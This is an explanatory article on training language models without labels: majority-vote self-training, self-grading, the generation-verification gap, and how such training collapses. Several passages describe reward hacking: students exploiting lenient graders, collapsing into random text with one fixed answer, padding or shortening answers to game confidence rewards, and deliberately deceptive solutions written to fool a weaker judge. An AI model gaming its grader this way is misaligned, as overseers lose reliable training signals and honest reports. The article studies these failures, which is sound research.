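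This conclusion requires the "old model" to be the student as it was just before each update. If the distance penalty stayed tied to the untrained student, the process would stop at p′ and never reach certainty. Real training also moves only a small part of the way to the optimum with each step, so He and colleagues assume that every step makes progress. Their proof needs that progress to be at least some fixed fraction of the remaining distance. They also assume that the majority answer never changes. Both assumptions held when they trained on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step.

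With fewer samples, chance can decide the vote between two answers that are about equally likely, and if the less likely one wins several early votes, it could become the most likely. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves, without assuming a stable majority, that training converges to the answer that was most likely at the start, provided there was only one such answer. However, the proof replaces the sampled vote with its average over all possible samples, so it doesn't account for chance variation in the votes.

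Steady progress is also a substantial assumption. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the simplest policy-gradient method can be exponentially slow even when the starting model has good coverage. In the example used for the proof, the average reward rises at every step while the probability of the best response collapses.

### Three questions worked through

A small invented test shows how the result applies to beating a teacher. The student answers question A correctly 60 per cent of the time. It answers question B correctly 45 per cent of the time, but its wrong answers are scattered, so the right answer is still the most common. On question C it is right 15 per cent of the time and gives the same wrong answer 70 per cent of the time. The table shows the chance of a right answer on a single attempt, with β = 1 and enough samples that the vote always picks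 the student's most common answer.

| Question | Untrained | After one full update | After two | Fully sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
| B | 45% | 69% | 86% | 100% |
| C | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0% |
| Mean | 40% | 52% | 60% | 67% |

On question B, the update multiplies the right answer's 0.45 by e, about 2.72, to get 1.22. The scattered wrong answers keep their 0.55, so the total is 1.77 and the right answer's share rises to 1.22 ÷ 1.77, or 0.69. On question C, the update instead multiplies the wrong answer's 0.70, to get 1.90. This brings the total to 2.20, so the right answer's share falls from 0.15 to 0.07.

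Suppose the example also includes a teacher that is right 55 per cent of the time on every question. The student starts 15 points behind on average, passes the teacher after two full updates and ends 12 points ahead, without any outside information. The teacher is still in a clear sense the better model, because its most common answer is right on all three questions. It loses because the test takes one attempt from each model and only the student has been trained to give its most common answer reliably. Scoring both by majority vote, with enough samples, would give the teacher 100 per cent and reverse the ranking.

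Claim (a), that the student outscores a larger model, is therefore true here but shows very little. Claim (b) is false, because training on the teacher's votes would have raised the student's chance of answering question C correctly from 15 to 32 per cent in one full update, and eventually towards 100. Claim (c), that the student is more accurate than its labels, is also false, because the student's own votes were right on two questions out of three and its final accuracy is the same.

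### Answers that fit together

The derivation treats each question as if it were the only one. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, treat the answers to all the questions as a set and ask how well they fit together. They define the coherence of a set of answers as

log₂ p(first answer) + log₂ p(second answer, given the first) + log₂ p(third answer, given the first two) + …

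The sum is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. Its negative is roughly the number of bits needed to encode the set using the model's probabilities, so a coherent set is one that compresses well.

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.30 to mayonnaise on both burgers and fries. The remaining 0.70 is spread evenly over four pairs, in which the burger gets mustard or something else and the fries get ketchup or something else. Mayonnaise loses each question taken separately, by 0.30 to 0.35, but mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, by 0.30 to 0.175. Coherence can therefore change which answer wins on a question. In the three-question test, the wrong favourite on question C might lose if it conflicted with the student's answers to A and B.

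There are too many possible sets of answers to search them all, so Qiu and colleagues use Gibbs sampling. The program starts with some answer to each question. It then repeatedly picks a question at random, shows the model the current answers to all the others, and draws a new answer. Debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument after reading the other's, is the same procedure with two "questions". Qiu and colleagues relate some other self-training methods to it more loosely.

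The account depends heavily on the pretrained model. In place of labels, it has only the model's expectations about which answers go together, which the model learned from human text. Qiu and colleagues say that the supervision comes from pretraining. Their main theorem shows that the best starting expectations are those closest to the process that generates the true answers, and they argue that a pretrained model's expectations are the closest available.

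The theorem only compares lower bounds on accuracy, and a method with a better lower bound can still do worse in practice, as Qiu and colleagues stress. It also assumes some labelled examples, and the bound rises above zero only when these far outnumber the bits needed to describe the full set of answers. For a student with no labels, the paper offers only a conjecture with a heuristic argument. The mathematics also assumes that the order of the questions doesn't affect the total, which is only approximately true of a language model.

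Falsehoods can also be coherent, as conspiracy theories often are. Qiu and colleagues argue that a false but consistent set of answers would still score badly, because it would conflict with much else that the model learned in pretraining. This seems right for isolated falsehoods, but it is less convincing for misconceptions that are common in the training text, where the false answers support one another. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the pretrained model's knowledge is enough to single out the truth.

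The experiments tested a Llama model with one billion parameters on sets of only 100 school mathematics problems. Under the best setting, 40 rounds of Gibbs sampling raised its average accuracy from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, but picking that round requires the answer key. Meta reports 44.4 per cent for the same model with different prompting, so the procedure may mostly have recovered ability that the initial prompt did not bring out.

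In another test, a much smaller model judged solutions by GPT-5, some of which were deliberately wrong but convincing. The smaller model gave the deceptive solutions higher probability than the honest ones when it judged each solution separately. But the honest solutions scored better on a measure of how well solutions to related problems predicted one another. Comparing answers can therefore make a grader's judgments informative even when its judgments of single answers are not, at least when the deceptive answers are written on request.

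### Does sharpening count as capability?

When the reward is the log-probability of a response, the reweighting formula makes the new probability proportional to the old one raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the update squares every probability and rescales. A program can sample from that distribution without training. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a sampling procedure by Karan and Du that does this approximately and reaches accuracy competitive with strong reinforcement learning. In such cases the benefit of training is speed, because the student answers in one attempt, while the untrained model needed a long search or dozens of votes.

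Reliability is useful because a user who asks a medical or legal question usually wants one answer and has no good way to choose among fifty. Gains in reliability also compound in longer tasks. A task that requires 20 independent steps to succeed will succeed 12 per cent of the time if each step is 90 per cent reliable, and 82 per cent of the time if each step is 99 per cent reliable.

But sharpening adds no answer the model could not already give, and it can remove some. In the three-question test, the untrained student has an 80 per cent chance of getting question C right at least once in ten attempts. Its average pass@10 over the three questions is 93 per cent. The fully sharpened student's pass@10 is 67 per cent, the same as its score on one attempt, because it gives the same answer to a question every time. With a reliable outside checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, the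 untrained student would be more useful.

"Could not already give" needs some care, since a language model typically gives almost any text a probability above zero. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) notes that a finite number of samples can't distinguish an impossible solution from a very rare one. It also distinguishes an untrained model's chance of producing a complete solution from its command of the individual skills that the solution requires. A model can have all the skills and still almost never combine them. If training makes each step reliable, the model may start to produce complete solutions that nobody would have found in thousands of samples from the untrained model. Mathematically this could still be a shift of probability, but in practice it would be a new ability.

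How often a model produces a behaviour before training matters even when the reward is accurate. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that all-or-nothing rewards failed to teach a behaviour that the untrained model almost never produced, because there were almost no successes to reinforce. Self-grading has the same limit as training on an answer key, and it may also reinforce a wrong answer among those the model does produce.

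### Where the proofs stop

The majority-vote theorem doesn't cover every kind of self-grading. He et al. extend it to several confidence-based rewards, but they give only a proof sketch, and one of these rewards, self-certainty, needs a separate analysis. They don't cover students that are prompted to grade their own answers, so the theorem doesn't apply to the loop of Yuan et al. or the HealthBench experiment. For these two, the generation-verification gap provides a condition that must hold for training to help, but it doesn't predict whether that condition will hold.

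The larger limitation is that the proof treats each question in isolation, while a real student uses the same parameters for every question, so an update prompted by one question changes the answers to others. He et al. observed this when training on problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the student's answers to two problems it had not trained on. The data-processing inequality allows such transfer because it limits the information in the model as a whole, and a method that the student uses correctly on question A may be what it needs on question C.

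*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* offers an explanation based on how updates add up. Each question in a batch pushes the student's parameters in some direction, and the update is the sum of these pushes. Correct labels tend to push partly in a shared direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of questions. If wrong votes push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of their number, so 256 such errors add up to about 16 times the push of one. The paper proves that the harm from unrelated errors becomes negligible in a large enough batch, however common they are. Errors that share a direction, however, do lasting harm at any batch size.

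The measurements fit this account. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own label accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the student's output on that question. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still pushed the student towards the correct answer on 82 per cent of them. The researchers also reversed 20 per cent of the labels in an answer key and compared the resulting update with the one from the correct key, using a measure that is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. The result was about 1 when they reversed labels at random, but 0.29 when they reversed them by a rule based on answer length. A student graded by a judge that consistently favours long answers is closer to the second case.

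The student's majority answer to question C might therefore become correct if it trained on C along with hundreds of other questions. On difficult mathematics problems outside the training set, 20 steps of training with voting corrected 13 of 66 wrong majority answers, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. This is direct evidence against the idea that the student's initial vote limits its later accuracy, but it comes from one Qwen model, and Qwen models have improved even when trained on rewards unrelated to correctness.

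*SIMIT* (Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence for transfer. Its student, which handles both images and text, writes practice questions that resemble the test questions, fixing each answer before it creates the picture. When the student trained separately for each test question and then reset, its scores rose by an average of 1.7 per cent across 17 benchmarks. When it trained on the practice material for all the test questions together, they rose by 6.4 per cent. Practice for one question evidently helped with others, though the student also had far more material to learn from when it trained on everything together.

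*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) appears to contradict the idea that the starting model decides the outcome. It proves that, under its assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds of self-rewarding. In that analysis, however, the early rounds make the model more consistent with itself without fitting it to any outside standard. The result therefore does not guarantee that a student will abandon a confidently held wrong answer.

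The cancellation argument is also limited because it describes only one update at a time. Over the nine steps the researchers tracked, errors from wrong votes built up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, and the student trained on an answer key still finished ahead on new problems. No theorem yet predicts how much a student can learn from its other answers before the errors those answers share outweigh the gains.

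## Experiments that measure checking and answering separately

Without any training, researchers can measure how much a model improves by filtering its own answers, which is called the generation-verification gap. The results show where checking is easier than answering, and so where that difference could explain a self-graded student's success.

### Mathematics, trivia and Sudoku

Song and colleagues made the broadest measurements. They tested base models (pretrained but not post-trained) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and checked each answer once. The researchers then dropped the answers with low marks and compared the accuracy of the rest with that of the full set.

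The experiments used several ways of checking. In the simplest, the model labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and the probability of "Correct" becomes the score. In another, the model writes a short justification before it gives a verdict or a mark out of ten. The table shows the Qwen-2 models on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), trivia (Natural Questions) and four-by-four Sudoku. Accuracy is in per cent and the gap is in percentage points. The relative gap is the percentage of the possible improvement that the filter achieved.

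| Task | Measure | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | Accuracy | 26.2 | 48.8 | 76.4 | 81.7 |
| | Gap | 0.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| | Relative gap | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.7 | 14.3 |
| Trivia | Accuracy | 6.5 | 13.9 | 29.1 | 41.5 |
| | Gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku | Accuracy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| | Gap | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

On the word problems, the gap shows no clear trend, but the relative gap grows with the computing power used in pretraining. Song and colleagues suggest that the relative gap rises by a similar amount each time computing power is multiplied by a fixed factor. The pattern has exceptions, and it disappeared in the post-trained Qwen models they tried, though not in the post-trained Llama 2 models. This matters because many self-graded students, including the one in the HealthBench experiment, had already been post-trained.

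The gap also depends on how the model checks. With Qwen-1.5 7B, three checking methods used separately gave gaps of 7.5, 4.0 and 1.8 points on the word problems, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 9.1 points. A single set of grading instructions can therefore miss errors that the model is able to detect.

In tests with two of the families, Song and colleagues also had one model check another's answers. The gap grew when a larger model checked the same student, and shrank when the same checker graded a larger student, because a better student's errors are harder to spot. At least on tasks like these, the results count against claim (b), that self-grading trains a student better than a stronger grader would.

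The gap on trivia was close to zero for nearly every model. Song and colleagues had expected this, since a model that never learned a fact has nothing to check an answer against. They used only the simple labelling method on trivia, but it gave the Qwen-2 models gaps of 2.4 to 5.3 points on the word problems, so the method probably doesn't explain the near-zero gaps.

The Sudoku results are more surprising. Checking a finished grid only requires looking for repeated numbers, yet most models gained nothing from checking their own answers. Qwen-2 72B roughly tripled its accuracy, from 8.8 to 25.8 per cent, and Llama 3.1 70B also gained, but Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B did not. A check that is easy for a short program can still be too hard for a language model. Song and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained plenty of graded mathematics but very few graded Sudokus.

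### Recognising a fact and recalling it

A later study, *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026), reports that models learn to check a fact before they can recall it, which seems to contradict the trivia result. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. The training text contained only statements. They then asked each model to supply the answer, to accept a true answer and to reject a false one.

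In all four model families, checking improved before recall. At some points a model checked facts well above chance while its recall was still near zero. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed and checking declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact's answer with a new one, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The first four columns below are their averages, in per cent. The last column, calculated from their recall figures, is the checking score a model would get if it correctly checked every fact it recalled and guessed on the rest.

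| Model | Recall | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers | Checking, average | Recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 82.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 68 |

For five of the six models, the last two columns are within two points of each other. Guessing can explain the difference between 45 per cent recall and 73 per cent checking, because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess than a basketball score. These averages therefore don't show that the models recognise facts they can't recall, but some narrower results do. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled half the scores, so recall plus guessing would give 75 per cent on checking. It accepted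 80 per cent of the true scores and rejected 88 per cent of the false ones, an average of 84 per cent.

Even real recognition of this kind may be of little use in self-grading. Davidson and colleagues made the false answers themselves, for example by changing a score by up to ten points, whereas a self-graded student has to reject its own errors, which it produced because they seemed likely. Their test with pop charts shows that plausible errors can be harder to reject. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same chart position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

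A model can also have a good average score at checking when the gap is zero. Suppose it knows half the facts perfectly and nothing about the rest. It will score 75 per cent at checking, but filtering its answers won't help, because it makes no errors on the facts it knows and can't tell which of its other answers are right.

### Puzzles and integrals

Self-grading should be most likely to succeed on tasks where checking follows a short, fixed procedure. One such task is Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6, 7 and 25 and a target of 171, finding 25 × 7 − 4 takes some searching, but checking it only requires doing two calculations and confirming that it uses only the given numbers.

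In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on this puzzle, using a frozen copy of the model as the training grader. The grader saw only the final answer, so a persuasive explanation couldn't affect the grade. They tried four sets of grading instructions. With each set, the grader rejected nearly all wrong answers early in training. With three of them, the student then found wrong answers that the grader accepted, and its true performance fell. With the fourth and most explicit set, the grader remained reliable and the student improved by about 20 per cent, much as it did when a program checked the answers.

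Integrals are similar, because one can check them by differentiating, which follows fixed rules. On a set of simple integrals, the grader accepted about 10 per cent of wrong answers and rejected about 10 per cent of right ones, but the student still improved.

Simonds and colleagues also report a version of claim (a), that the student outscores a larger model. After practising on synthetic integrals and grading its own answers, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 43 per cent on a qualifying exam for the MIT Integration Bee, compared with 42 per cent for GPT-4o. The exam has 20 questions, so the lead equals a fifth of a question.

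Another of their results is more informative about checking. With GPT-4o as the training grader, a different student rose from 50 to 67 per cent on the same exam. This student was already better than GPT-4o at solving integrals, but GPT-4o evidently graded them well enough to teach it.

He and colleagues used Countdown to compare self-grading with a reward based on the student's confidence. They trained two small base models on 4,000 puzzles, and both reached higher accuracy when they judged their own expressions than with the confidence reward. In their other experiments, students eventually collapsed when trained with confidence or voting rewards, but not when they judged their own answers. In the self-judging runs, the share of correct verdicts fell around step 200, as the student began to exploit the grader, then recovered and settled above one half, while true performance kept rising.

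He et al. take the recovery as a sign of genuine learning. The rise in true performance supports this interpretation, but the recovery in the verdicts' accuracy is weaker evidence, because a grader that accepts every answer becomes more accurate whenever the student does, without getting better at grading.

They classify this reward as external, arguing that a procedure for checking arithmetic stays reliable however good the student becomes. That is true of a calculator, but a language model doing the arithmetic can misread an expression or overlook a number used twice. In a comparison of two grading prompts, the 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one, while its post-trained version succeeded with both, rising from just over 60 per cent to more than 80. The student's ability to follow grading instructions seems to matter about as much as how easy the check is in principle.

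### Programs and proofs

A computer program is easy to check against a good set of tests. Without good tests, the checker has to work out what the program does and look for an input that breaks it, which can be as hard as writing the program. Similarly, software can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but someone checking a proof in ordinary mathematical prose has to fill in the omitted steps and decide whether each one holds.

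Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a gap between checking and writing prose proofs did not appear by itself. Models trained to reach correct final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. When a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier could easily find the error.

The researchers therefore trained a verifier to check proofs. They collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier's reward was one minus the distance between its score and the mathematician's. But a verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaw. So mathematicians also scored the verifier's written criticisms, and the researchers trained a second model to judge whether the flaws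 were real. After they added this model's judgment to the reward, the average quality of the criticisms, as scored by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

The verifier then became the training grader for a student that had to write both a proof and an assessment of it. Leaving aside a requirement about format, the reward was

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

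The quality term falls to zero if the student rates a worthless proof as perfect. A failed proof earns 0.24 if the student assesses it accurately, but nothing if the student falsely claims success.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians assessed those proofs. The model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, but the project's own verifier, which had helped train the model, judged that test.

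Shao and colleagues show that a model can learn to check prose proofs well enough to improve at writing them. Their result is weak evidence that a model can do so without human help, because mathematicians supplied the standard of proof.

### Accepting wrong answers

Before training, the proof-checkers' main fault was leniency, which other studies also report. In the table of facts above, GPT-5.4 accepted true statements more reliably than it rejected false ones. More reasoning widened the gap, raising its acceptance of true statements from 82 to 90 per cent and lowering its rejection of false ones from 64 to 61 per cent.

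*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied the problem with programming tasks and abstract visual puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. In a second setup, before the judge decided, another copy of the stronger model examined the answer and said whether it agreed.

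Judges were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when they saw only the proposer's argument. In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the share of right answers it rejected roughly unchanged. The critics also erred mostly toward leniency and seldom made up objections. One judge, Claude Opus 4.5, however, tended to reject correct answers when it saw them without any argument.

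Elasky and colleagues argue that false positives are the worse error in training because they reward bad reasoning, while false negatives only withhold a reward. This understates the harm of false negatives under an update like GRPO. If the grader rejects one correct attempt and accepts another, the rejected one gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely.

The study also shows that a model's being better at checking answers than at producing them may not be enough to make it a useful critic. The stronger models solved 60 to 74 per cent of the tasks and checked answers correctly 76 to 91 per cent of the time. A critic that approved everything would score about as well as the proposer, so most of this improvement reflects real checking. The gap was positive in all five pairs, but the critic helped the judge in only three. In the other two, the critic was no better than the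 judge at spotting errors, and the judges often summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

### Judging research proposals

Some work can't be checked quickly. The surest way to find out whether a research proposal is good is to carry it out, which can take months. *TASTE*, a benchmark published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, asks models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic explains that human judgment has to serve as the correct answer in such cases, so the benchmark concentrates on pairs where the researchers agreed.

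The best model matched the researchers' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human expert and 50 per cent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error on the model's score is about 5 points, so the score is only about two standard errors above chance.

A reader of the *TASTE* forum post objected that the researchers and the models both had too few resources. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models used little text for reasoning and had no web search. More effort might raise both scores, but a training grader has to mark thousands of answers, so it will usually work under similar limits.

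The HealthBench task was also open-ended, but the student could apply the physicians' narrow criteria. A model that can't identify the better of two proposals might still be able to check whether a proposal includes a control group.

### When the answers change during training

All these scores measure a checker's performance on a particular set of answers, but training shifts the answers towards whatever the checker accepts.

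An invented example shows how a good checker can become a bad reward. A student's answers are 40 per cent correct, 58.8 per cent wrong in ordinary ways, and 1.2 per cent wrong in a way that exploits a loophole. The checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers, 3 per cent of the ordinary wrong ones and 95 per cent of the loophole answers. It looks excellent on a fixed test because it accepts only about 5 per cent of wrong answers overall.

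If each round of training reproduces the accepted answers in proportion, the student is 97 per cent correct after two rounds. But loophole answers are slightly more likely to pass than correct ones, so their share keeps growing. After about 65 rounds they outnumber the correct answers, and after 100 the student is right only 13 per cent of the time. The checker's standard has not changed, and its average score for the student is higher than ever. Real updates are less regular, but the three sets of grading instructions that failed in the Countdown experiment did so in much the same way.

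The useful part of the signal can also disappear with repeated training. When Song and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen-1.5 models on the word-problem answers the models had accepted, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size. The 7-billion-parameter model also became less likely to find at least one right answer in many attempts, apparently because it had settled on wrong answers that the checker approved. The same decline occurred when a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers, but not when they were checked against an answer key.

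One remedy is to keep training the verifier. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, as the student improved, Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and used further checks to confirm any flaw it reported. A proof with enough confirmed criticisms got the lowest score those criticisms supported, and a proof with no confirmed flaw counted as correct. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. They then used these labels to train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, the labels replaced human scoring entirely, and they agreed well with the mathematicians' judgments in quality checks.

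## Training without labels compared with training on an answer key

When two copies of a model train on the same problems, one rewarded by its own votes or confidence and the other by true answers, the difference between their scores measures how much performance the model loses by training without the answer key. In short runs this difference is often close to zero. In longer runs the self-graded copy's score usually collapses while its reward keeps rising.

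### Training on the test questions without their answers

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) is the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues. Unusually, the student trains on the same questions it will be tested on, without seeing the answers. The method takes a majority vote over 64 attempts at each question but uses only 32 of them to update the student. Each benchmark has a separate training run. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct before and after training. GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and the other three benchmarks are mathematics.

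| Student | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

For comparison, Zuo and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 questions with their true answers. They expected this copy to set an upper limit, and the voting student's learning curve stayed close to the copy's curve.

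The two rewards may have produced similar gains partly because much of the improvement was easy to teach. Before training, a smaller student from the same family wrote an average of 2,339 word-pieces on the easiest MATH-500 questions, with a limit of 3,072. After training it wrote 624. An attempt that reaches the limit without stating an answer scores zero, and either reward will teach a student to stop and answer. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 64.5 on MATH-500, rather than 46.7, but allowed somewhat longer attempts and accepted a correct answer boxed anywhere in the text. The smaller student also gained most on the easiest of the five difficulty levels, where it rose 45 points, compared with 17 on the hardest.

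### How a student can pass its own vote

The more surprising claim is that the trained student's single attempts beat the untrained student's majority vote. He and colleagues checked this with votes of up to 1,024 attempts. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8 per cent by vote before training and 68.1 per cent on single attempts afterwards. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the figures were 37.3 and 48.9. (He and colleagues label the test AIME 2024, but the scores after training are the ones that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC.)

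*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two sources of error in a vote. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may be too small to identify it. More attempts fix only the second problem. The smaller student's vote scored 38.4 per cent with 32 attempts and slightly less with 1,024, so nearly all its remaining errors were cases where its most common answer was wrong.

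If training on one question did not affect the answers to others, training on votes would make those errors permanent, as the sharpening theorem implies. TTRL can correct them because training on one question does change the answers to others, and because it takes a new vote each time a question comes round. Suppose a student gets a question right in 30 per cent of attempts, and in 35 per cent drops a minus sign and reaches the same wrong answer. The first vote is wrong. Training on questions with correct votes then reduces the student's sign errors, and by the next pass the shares are 38 and 27 per cent. The vote is now right, and from then on training on this question helps. Zuo and colleagues found that both the student's votes and its single attempts improved during training.

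They also credit what they call lucky hits. On AIME 2024, the 7B student's first votes were right on only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards matched those an answer key would have given. Suppose that ten attempts end in 9, 9, 12 and seven other numbers, all different, and that 12 is correct. The vote picks 9. The seven other answers get 0, as they would from the key, so seven rewards out of ten are right. But GRPO then gives each attempt ending in 9 an advantage of +2 and every other attempt −0.5, including the correct one. Most of the rewards can therefore be accurate even when the update pushes the student towards a wrong answer on that question. Any later progress towards 12 has to come from training on other questions.

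The evidence for claim (c), that the student is more accurate than its labels, is mixed. After training, the student's single attempts were clearly more accurate than the votes it started with, but still less accurate than votes taken among the trained student's own attempts.

### Parity, then collapse

TTRL tests the student on the same questions it practised. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used different problems for training and testing in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each of three collections of problems, once graded by majority vote and once by the true answers, and tested it on recent AIME and AMC problems. For two of the collections, 12,000 problems from MATH and 919 from older AIME papers, the best scores from training with votes matched those from training with true answers within statistical error.

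The third collection was DAPO, about 17,400 harder competition problems. The voting student at first kept pace with the student trained on the answer key, but it peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then got much worse, while the other student went on improving. At its peak, the voting student had reached about 75 per cent of the other's final performance. Each update used 16 problems, so it peaked before it had seen every problem once. The voting student also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the problems.

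After the collapse, the student responded to every problem with nearly random text followed by the same final answer. This earns the full reward, because attempts that always end in the same answer always agree. Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of labelled problems to decide when, which works but requires an answer key for those problems.

He et al. studied the collapse most thoroughly, mainly with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO problems. For a while, training with voting matched or beat training with the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Then the student's answers kept growing more consistent while its accuracy fell.

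They varied the training settings one at a time to test whether poor tuning caused the collapse. Students collapsed within 180 updates with 32 attempts per problem and within 220 with 16, while those with eight or fewer lasted a full pass through the data. More attempts make each vote more reliable, but they also strengthen the push towards the winning answer. Splitting each batch into tiny updates caused the fastest collapse, within 20 updates, because the student had changed by the time most of the rewards were applied to it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model delayed the collapse by about 40 updates. In a longer run with the most stable combination of settings, the student still collapsed at around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes.

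Models differed widely in how long they lasted under voting. The Llama 3.1 8B base model collapsed by update 40 and the Qwen2.5 1.5B base model by update 200, but a version of the Qwen model that had trained on a stronger model's reasoning was still stable when the run ended. Across seven models, those that lasted longer under voting also gained more from training on an answer key. He and colleagues propose using the time to collapse as a test of whether a model is worth training, since it takes little compute.

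### Five rewards and their failures

Voting was one of five rewards that He and colleagues compared, each with its own tuning. The other four use the student's confidence.

| Reward | What raises it | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Attempts that end in the same answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Predictions far from uniform at each position | Slow decline, after smaller gains |
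| Probability of the whole answer | Few word-pieces, each of them likely | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Text that is predictable on average | Repetition |
| Negative entropy | Few plausible options at each position | Repetition |

The failures follow from how the reward is calculated. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces, each below one, so this reward favors short answers. Ten word-pieces with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.35, and a hundred give 0.00003. Using an average instead removes the penalty for length, but the student can then raise its reward by padding an answer with repeated phrases, because repeated text is easy to predict.

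To examine the process more closely, He and colleagues trained the student on one problem at a time, in 25 separate runs, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 runs, training made the student more confident without changing whether its answer was correct. In two runs the answer went from wrong to right, and in one it went from right to wrong. The outcome depended mostly on whether the attempt with the highest reward was usually correct.

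The two problems that went from wrong to right are the same two the student learned to solve when it trained on six other problems, one at a time, with mostly wrong rewards. Since it learned to solve them in both cases, it was probably close to solving them already. A larger test used 32 problems on which a vote of 64 attempts had been wrong. The votes during training were almost all wrong too, but the student still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. Something other than correct labels produced that gain, and random rewards have had similar effects on Qwen models.

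### Why the number of problems matters

That run did not collapse, apparently because its problem set was small. He and colleagues trained the student on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 updates each. It stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. They suggest that a student with few problems memorises them through small, local changes. After 600 updates, the student with 512 problems had drifted about twice as far from the starting model as the one with 32. This would also explain why TTRL is fairly safe from collapse. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and although MATH-500 has 500, Zuo and colleagues went through them only ten times.

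Memorisation doesn't explain why a student trained on many problems would end up giving the same answer to all of them. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. Some changes to the student affect its answer to only one problem, while others, such as a general bias towards the number 2, shift all its answers the same way. When there are N problems, the preference specific to each problem receives 1/N of the training signal, but every problem reinforces the shared preference. Adding problems therefore makes the individual preferences slower to settle, which gives the shared preference more time to dominate.

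In Ding's simplest model every problem has two possible answers, and the vote is among three attempts. If p is the probability of the first answer, the average push towards it is

push = p × (1 − p) × (2p − 1)

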